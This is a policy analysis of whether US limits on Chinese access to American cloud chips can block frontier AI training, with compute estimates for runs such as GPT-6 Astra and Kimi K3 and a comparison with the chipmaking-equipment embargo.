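Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate it. The group prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Otherwise, it uses the number of chips and the length of the run. If it can't use either method, it may compare the model's test scores with those of other models. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even a confident estimate could be three times too high or too low, and a speculative one could be off by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models in the database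 have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run than GPT-6 Astra's may already have taken place.

### The arithmetic

The size of a run follows from four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. A B200 has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. In that time one B200 performs

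2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²¹ operations.

One can check this against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and Huang said they were Blackwells. If each chip performs 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, 100,000 chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence if Epoch AI based its estimate on the same number of chips.

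| Chips (B200s, or assumed similar) | Operations in 100 days | Share of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 333, just under the November rule's threshold | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| 2,300, INF Tech in Indonesia | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| 10,000, low estimate for ByteDance in the US | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 8% |
| 15,000, Tencent in Japan | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 12% |
| 60,000, central estimate for ByteDance | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 200,000, high estimate for ByteDance | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 165% |

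The largest rental that needs no license is about 360 times too small for a training run like GPT-6 Astra's. With 60,000 chips, ByteDance could roughly match the computing power used to train Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. It could match GPT-6 Astra's total by running those chips for 200 days instead of 100. With 10,000 chips, matching GPT-6 Astra would take more than three years.

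An Astra-sized run in 100 days takes about 120,000 B200s. By this arithmetic, it would need about fifty times as many chips as INF Tech had. Tan's remark that INF Tech's chips were orders of magnitude too few implies a need for 230,000, roughly twice the figure calculated here.

ByteDance could need even fewer chips, because a B200 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If ByteDance trained entirely with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, 60,000 chips would match GPT-6 Astra's total in 100 days. In practice, developers do some of the calculation at higher precision and find it harder to keep the chips busy with 8-bit numbers, so the requirement is probably between 60,000 and 120,000 chips.

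All of this assumes that ByteDance can use all the chips for one training run. They would have to be in one place, or in a few buildings with very fast links between them, and ByteDance would have to take them all off other work for more than three months. If it rents them to recommend videos or answer chatbot users, it has probably spread them over several cities, and perhaps over several cloud companies. Somebody would then have to move the servers or build a new network before ByteDance could use them for one run.

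### How large a frontier run may be in 2028

Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from September 2026, the largest training run would use about 8 × 10²⁷ operations at the start of 2028 and 4 × 10²⁸ at the end.

Recent growth has been much slower. GPT-6 Astra's total is less than twice that of Grok 4, which came out fourteen months earlier. At that pace, the largest run would take only about 2 × 10²⁷ operations at the start of 2028 and a little over 3 × 10²⁷ at the end. These figures are estimates and the true growth could be quite different, but there is another reason to expect a slowdown. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks lengthening them may stop helping after 2027, because a run that takes too long is out of date before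 it finishes. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

Some laboratories may also hold back deliberately. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. Anthropic responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the company's own figures and discusses what such limits should measure. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

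The hardware plans suggest a growth rate between the two. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI is preparing 400,000 chips for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. If they are about as fast as B200s, they could perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is probably the best single guess for the start of 2028, within a range of 2 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷. For the end of 2028, the range of 3 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁸ is too wide for a single guess to be useful.

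### Leading models that needed less

On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At 40 percent utilization, 13,000 B200s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The 15,000 that Tencent signed up for in Japan could do so in less time.

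The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about the size of AI models, replies that the statement is consistent with a higher total for Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but thinks a developer who knew the methods discovered since then could train an equally good model with about a third as many, or 10²⁶.

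Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He adds that computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and the later stages of training.

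Anthropic has a policy reason for saying this. Since June it has wanted lawmakers to regulate large developers' models above 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, and its disclosure is a good argument for that change, but the lower threshold would also cover more of its own models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A Chinese company might therefore need more than 13,000 chips to train an equally good model.

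Followers have an advantage, though, because they can copy methods that others have found. One older estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most efficient models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a much faster decline, by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Even at the threefold rate, a run that needs 13,000 B200s today would need about 4,000 a year from now, although the leading models would be more capable by then.

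Frontier scale still depends on the size of the largest training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations is no longer unusual, and Epoch AI's trend implies about 30 models above that size by early 2027. But a Chinese company could train a model close to the world's best on an American cloud without reaching frontier scale, so the block, strictly defined, would still hold.

### Why scattered chips are worth less

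The chips in a large training run have to pool their results after every step, so one slow link holds up all of them. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each site's result is 5.6 trillion bytes. A connection between two cities that carries 100 billion bits per second would take seven and a half minutes to send it once. If each step's calculation takes a few seconds, the chips would be idle almost all the time.

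A developer can reduce the waiting by letting each site take many training steps alone before the sites exchange results. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The sites took about 100 steps between exchanges and compressed what they sent. Prime Intellect reported that the chips spent 83 percent of the time computing, or 96 percent when all the sites were in the United States.

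Those are good results, but the run was small. It took about 6 × 10²² operations (six times the number of parameters times the trillion pieces of text in the training data), some 16,000 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Keeping a model learning well is also harder when its copies drift apart between exchanges, so a run that keeps 83 percent of its computing time may lose more than 17 percent of the learning.

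Large developers have gone much further with fast private links. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, which it released in 2025. Both projects were backed by companies that could plan the sites and the network together. A Chinese developer could get similar links by renting several sites from one hyperscaler, but the hyperscaler would know it was serving one very large customer. If the sites were abroad, BIS would also count them together as linked data centers.

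A developer trying to hide would have to rent from many unrelated companies. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, it would need 39 rentals of 333 B200s each if nothing were wasted, or 47 at the 83 percent efficiency that Prime Intellect achieved. Each site would also need to hold a full copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 trillion bytes for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A site's 333 B200s would have about 60 trillion bytes, so the model would fit with little room for anything else. The plan isn't obviously impossible, but the run would be about 1,700 times the size of INTELLECT-1, and one careful provider could interrupt it.

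The same difficulty limits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what an Astra-sized run needs, but dealers often sell the chips a few hundred at a time to many buyers.

### Work that scattered chips can do

Pretraining, the first stage of training, needs a single large cluster more than later stages do. In this stage, the model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts problems such as programming tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good answers.

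Reinforcement learning often uses most of its computing to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Copies of the model in different cities can generate these without exchanging data during an attempt. They send back the finished text, which is tiny compared with the model's parameters, and occasionally receive an updated model. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, with contributors around the world. INTELLECT-2 started from an existing Chinese model and improved on it only modestly, but it showed that the arrangement works.

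This matters because developers get a growing share of their progress from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although o3 had the worse pretraining result.

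Researchers can also scatter experiments, running hundreds of small ones separately. Companies can scatter the work of serving users too, because each copy of a finished model answers its own requests. Together these uses take far more computing power than the final training run of any one model. Renting 13,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for 100 days would cost about $220 million at about $7 per chip per hour, the late-November price in a market index shown beside The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also notes that, counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

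Chinese developers are much further behind in total computing power than in the computing power for any single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI had two to three million. All Chinese companies together seem to rent one to two million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

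Cloud rules could therefore hurt a Chinese developer without preventing its largest training run. It might keep one good cluster for pretraining but lose the chips it uses to test ideas, run reinforcement learning and earn revenue from users. But those uses are also the easiest to split into rentals below BIS's threshold.

### Kimi K3 and the chips behind it

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the best evidence of what a Chinese developer can do with a limited number of chips. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Stanciuc reported that it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

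Moonshot trained its model on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg investigation that The Next Web summarizes. Several sources told Bloomberg that the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s and declined to name the chip, but it did not deny the arrangement. If the sources are right, the cluster could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is 7 percent of the total used to train GPT-6 Astra. About 8,800 B200s could do the same. If the chips were the weaker H20s, the cluster could perform only about 10²⁵ operations in that time.

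Moonshot may have used other chips. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused the company of illegally acquiring Blackwells. The US government says Moonshot also rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether it rented or bought them. The length of the run isn't public, so 7 × 10²⁵ is a guide to the size of the cluster, not a measurement of the run.

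Moonshot also improved its methods. It trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on Nvidia H800s (InfoQ, 2025). According to the cloud provider Hyperstack, Moonshot says K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times more efficiently than K2.

It is unclear whether the 20,000 chips were in China or abroad. If they were in Malaysia, a similar rental would now need a license, since it would be 26 times BIS's threshold. If they were in China, neither the November rule nor a block on American clouds would have affected the run. Nothing in the reports connects the run to an American hyperscaler. Kimi K3 shows how few chips a strong model can need, but not that Chinese developers need American clouds to get them.

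Moonshot's expectations suggest that chips abroad matter. People familiar with the company said that it usually leaves about six months between major releases, and that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch this to a year or more, The Business Times reported on 26 November. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but a source said the new American rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

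These sources are anonymous, and people close to a company have reasons to overstate or understate the delay. A doubling is still plausible, because Rhodium Group's estimate implies that Chinese companies would lose about half of their computing power if Washington closed every route, and a developer with half the chips needs about twice as long for the same work. Chinese companies also have limited alternatives at home, since one of Huawei's largest data centers has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Even with such a delay, development would continue, and Moonshot would release about two major models by the end of 2028 instead of four.

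### Learning from American models

A developer can save computing power by training its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. The better model's developer has already done the experiments and reinforcement learning that made those answers good, so the developer using them can skip some of that work.

After a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has accused Alibaba's AI laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, but The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence. If his claim is true, Moonshot would have needed more than 20,000 Hopper chips to train Kimi K3 without distilling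 Fable.

Distillation only partly replaces chips. A company that distills a stronger model still has to pretrain a large model of its own, and it needs access to the stronger one, which is getting harder to obtain. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. Three days before the article appeared, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

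### How many chips would break the block

The answer depends on whether one judges by the size of the run or by the quality of the model:

| What the developer wants to match | Operations | B200s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Up to 10²⁶ | Up to 13,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 120,000 |
| The largest run at the start of 2028 | 2 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ | 260,000 to 1 million |
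| The largest run at the end of 2028 | 3 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁸ | 390,000 to 5 million |

These counts assume 16-bit training at 40 percent utilization on chips that work as one cluster. Faster chips, 8-bit training or a longer run would lower them. Developers will have faster chips than the B200 by 2028, so the last two rows overstate how many machines they would install.

By the strict test, the block would fail today if a Chinese company pooled about 120,000 B200s on an American cloud. ByteDance could already do that if the center's highest estimate of its American rentals is correct, but not if the central estimate is. By the start of 2028, it would need at least 260,000 B200s, more than four times the central estimate. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese hyperscalers only to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029. If ByteDance's American rentals grew no faster than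 that, they would fall further behind the largest training runs each year, and the block could hold in 2028 without any new law.

To keep Chinese companies from training models as good as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, Washington would have to hold them below about 13,000 B200s in one cluster. Only the lowest estimates for ByteDance are below that, and Moonshot seems to have come close to the American leaders with the equivalent of 9,000 B200s.

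## What the embargo on chipmaking equipment shows

How much Chinese developers need rented American chips depends partly on how many good chips China can make. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have tried to limit that number by restricting the machines that make chips. Their embargo is the closest precedent for the cloud rules, and parts of it are seven years old, long enough to have produced results. The allies kept the most advanced machines out of China. They restricted older machines late and unevenly, and Chinese chipmakers bought many of them.

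### The machines

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The previous generation uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometers. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, pass the light through a film of water to sharpen the image. ASML also makes most of these.

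Longer wavelengths print coarser lines, but a factory can partly compensate for this with multipatterning, which splits one layer of the circuit into several patterns and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers, so the chips cost more and a larger share of them fail.

Factories also need machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. The main suppliers are ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

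### How the restrictions grew

Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. From 2019 the Dutch government withheld the export license ASML needed, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, as Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* notes.

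Restrictions on other machines came later. In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to send American tools to advanced Chinese chip factories and for Americans to help those factories. Japan and the Netherlands added their own license requirements in 2023, which covered ASML's better immersion machines. In October 2023, BIS added more types of tools and extended its license requirement to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

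BIS went much further in December 2024. It imposed new controls on 24 types of tools and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and made 140 additions to the Entity List, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS also claimed authority over some foreign-made machines merely because they contained a chip made with American technology.

Congress may go further with the MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills in the House defense bill. The act would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* says the bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and gives allies 150 days to align their own rules. Stanciuc's *Netherlands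 calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners.

### What China could still buy

In 2024 Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five main suppliers. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, when many of the restrictions began, according to ARY News' report on a congressional investigation, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials'.

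*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives two reasons why Chinese factories could still buy equipment. Many of the bans covered particular Chinese companies and left the rest of the country free to buy. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, before BIS's December rules. American, Japanese and Dutch rules also differed, so Japanese and Dutch suppliers could serve some Chinese factories that American suppliers could not.

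BIS was also lenient with licenses at times. It put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on the Entity List in 2020 but adopted a permissive policy for license applications involving the company and kept approving them.

Chinese companies used the time before each restriction to stock up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, and others accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, before the new controls on it took effect. Parts also kept circulating on secondary markets, where Chinese engineers found components of older ASML machines that they used in an EUV prototype.

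ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 percent in 2026 (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Some of that fall probably reflects the earlier buying spree, since a factory that ordered its machines in 2024 doesn't need to buy them again in 2026.

### The chips China makes without EUV

SMIC has used immersion machines and multipatterning to reach what the industry calls the 5–7 nanometer class, a name that no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use to make Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay in the same class until at least the end of the decade.

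A less mature process also spoils more chips, and large chips suffer most because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random,

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

where a die is one piece of silicon. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, only about 18 percent of dies would be good at 665 square millimeters, the size Huawei used in its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C. At 400 square millimeters, the size in this year's Ascend 950, about 35 percent would be good. Real yields are probably higher, because manufacturers can switch off faulty parts of a die and sell the rest, but the formula helps explain why Huawei chose smaller dies when it began to depend more on SMIC. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

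Epoch AI's estimates show how far Huawei trails Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, even though about 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips this year use foreign memory that it stored or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stored memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Its 2028 output would be roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, or a little over 400,000 B200s. Huawei would need most of a year's output to equip one cluster for a training run at the low end of the range for late 2028.

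McGuire argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is roughly right if only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory are counted, since Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. It doesn't fit Epoch AI's total of 880,000, because a hundred times that is 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia will make this year.

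The EUV ban has kept Chinese chips behind, but the memory controls, which are only two years old, probably explain more of the current shortage. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026, and expects the weaker performance of its chips, which the ban affects, to matter more by 2028.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei has put some of its best chips at a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. For Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the size of the campus from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the power available for chips. Then they used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

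They estimated that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they found, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it. The campus has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the campus's share to 5.5 percent.

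The estimate also shows how much renting matters to Chinese companies. If ByteDance rents 60,000 Blackwells in the United States, as the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates, it has about two-thirds more computing power there than Huawei has at Horinger.

On paper, Horinger is still big enough for serious training. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is 30 percent of the training total for GPT-6 Astra, but nearly three times the maximum for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. In practice, Huawei's software makes its chips hard to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

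Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It could then perform 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, less than a quarter of the low estimate for the largest training run at that time. A Chinese company trying to train at frontier scale in 2028 will therefore probably still want Nvidia chips.

### China's own lithography machines

China has had an EUV prototype since early 2025. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, drawing on a Reuters investigation, says former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips at the time of the report. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters 2030 was more realistic. Precision optics, which ASML gets from Carl Zeiss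 in Germany, are a major obstacle.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's commercial machines have sources of 250 watts or more. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

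Chinese companies are further along with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that they began producing immersion machines this summer. But they make only about five a year, against ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). James adds that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, which is less impressive than it sounds because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment.

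### Do embargoes speed up self-reliance?

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. ASML has billions of dollars at stake, but IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) similarly argues that the blockade spurred the EUV project. The dates fit, since the Reuters investigation describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which would have begun around the time the Dutch refused ASML its license.

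Even before the embargo, Beijing wanted China to make its own chips. Its 2015 plan, "Made in China 2025," set targets for domestic production. The embargo may have persuaded Chinese companies to take the goal more seriously, since a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine.

An embargo can speed up China's search for a substitute and still leave the country worse off for years. If ASML had been free to sell EUV machines from 2019, SMIC could have spent the past seven years learning to use them. Instead, China has a prototype that may produce its first chips between 2028 and 2030, and would then need several more years to reach mass production. Epoch AI concludes that the controls haven't stopped Huawei but have delayed it considerably and cost it a lot of money. The doves' case is stronger over twenty years than over two, because ASML will have permanently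 lost a large market if the embargo leads China to build equally good machines sooner than it otherwise would have.

Losing American clouds probably would not have the same effect. It would give Chinese developers a reason to buy more from Huawei, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. In September it shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). New customers might pay higher prices and help finance new factories, but those factories would need machines and memory that are already scarce. A cutoff is therefore unlikely to increase China's chip output much by 2028.

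Software could improve faster. Epoch AI describes how developers who push Huawei's chips to their limits find faults that Huawei can fix, which attracts more developers. American developers have done this for Nvidia for years. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but to use Chinese ones at extra cost when Western chips are hard to get. A cutoff would push them to do so, and some of what they learned would help Huawei permanently. This is the doves' best evidence that cloud controls could backfire, stronger than anything in the history of lithography.

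### Comparing machines with rented chips

| | Chipmaking machines | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One for EUV, a handful for most other tools | A few American hyperscalers, plus many smaller and foreign clouds |
| Size and traceability | ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year | Nvidia makes about 5.9 million chips a year |
| Servicing | Factories need parts and engineers for years | The provider runs the chips every day |
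| Allied agreement | Essential, because key suppliers are Dutch and Japanese | Unnecessary for American clouds, useful for foreign ones |
| Time to build a substitute | A decade or more for EUV | No time if another cloud has spare chips, up to two years for a new building |
| Withdrawing access | The buyer keeps the machine | The provider can end access at once |

Washington's advantage over companies that rent computing power is clearest after the deal is done. A machine that ASML delivered to Shanghai in 2023 is still making chips, and the most the allies can do is cut off parts and repairs. They have been slow to do even that, which is why the MATCH Act deals with servicing. A chipmaker can also prepare by stockpiling spare parts or learning to make them. An AI developer can't stockpile computing time, so its training stops when the cloud provider ends the lease.

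American clouds are also easier to control because Washington doesn't need Dutch or Japanese consent to tell Microsoft whom it may serve. To stop EUV sales, Washington had to persuade the Dutch government, and the dispute over the MATCH Act shows that persuasion has limits. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says the Netherlands objects over sovereignty as well as economic risk.

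Rented chips, however, are much easier to replace. Only ASML can sell an EUV machine, but a Japanese or European cloud can offer the same Nvidia chips as Amazon. If none has enough to spare, a developer can build a new site. Horinger's buildings have each taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation, and a similar Huawei building elsewhere took an estimated 550 days. A developer that started today and built at the faster pace would finish in June 2028, too late for the earlier deadline but in time for the later one. The developer would still need chips, so the cloud rules, unlike the EUV ban, depend on the chip controls.

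Cloud customers can also hide their identity more easily than the buyer of an EUV machine, which is enormous, hard to move, and needs ASML's engineers to install it. Renting computing power is more comparable to buying wafers from a chip factory. In 2024 Huawei got around US controls and bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company, even though TSMC is a sophisticated supplier with a lot to lose and had to handle the chip's design to make it.

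A cloud company could quite plausibly have a hidden customer large enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, because renting the chips for that run costs about $220 million, less than half of what Sophgo spent. A hidden customer spending the $18.4 billion needed for 230,000 chips is less plausible.

### Lessons for the cloud rules

Chinese chipmakers responded to the equipment controls by buying more of the equipment that remained legal. Chinese developers could similarly rent more chips in US data centers, which they can still do without a license. If ByteDance's estimated 60,000 chips there grew by 66 percent in two years, as Chinese equipment purchases did, it would have about 100,000. That would be slightly too few to complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 100 days, and well short of the 260,000 or more that a frontier run may need at the start of 2028. But renting could grow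 faster than equipment purchases did, because signing a contract takes much less time than building a factory.

SMIC's history is a reason to watch license decisions more closely than the text of the rules. SMIC could still buy equipment under license after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020, though the listing appeared to cut it off. BIS reviews large cloud rentals abroad case by case, so its limits on them could also prove weaker in practice than their text suggests.

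The equipment bans often named particular companies, so others could buy the same machines. BIS avoided this mistake in its November 2026 rule, which applies to every company headquartered in China. Within the United States, however, the existing tools, such as Treasury sanctions, still apply to one company at a time.

Advance warning badly weakened the controls on memory but should weaken those on rented chips less. Operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a license. A developer could finish a training run in those weeks, but it couldn't stockpile computing the way Huawei stockpiled two years' worth of memory.

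The EUV ban has held for seven years largely because the machine is so hard to copy. Data centers are easier to copy, so the ban is a poor guide to how long a block on American clouds would last. A cloud block would need constant enforcement, especially against customers who lie about who they are.

BIS could adapt one of its equipment controls to deal with such customers. In January 2025, after Huawei's purchases through Sophgo came to light, BIS told foreign chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, as Morrison Foerster explains. Cloud companies face no such presumption and need a license only if they know that a customer is Chinese. BIS could require them to treat any very large customer abroad as Chinese until the customer proves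 otherwise. A front company would then have to produce convincing evidence of who owns it, rather than rely on the provider not finding out.

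## Whether Washington will keep and enforce the rules

BIS kept approving licenses for SMIC after putting it on the Entity List, and it could do the same for Chinese companies that rent chips. The November 2026 rule leaves each application to the judgment of officials who work for a president negotiating with Beijing. A block on frontier training would last only if those officials kept refusing the largest applications for two years and acted quickly against operators that never apply.

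### A rule that other departments wrote

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

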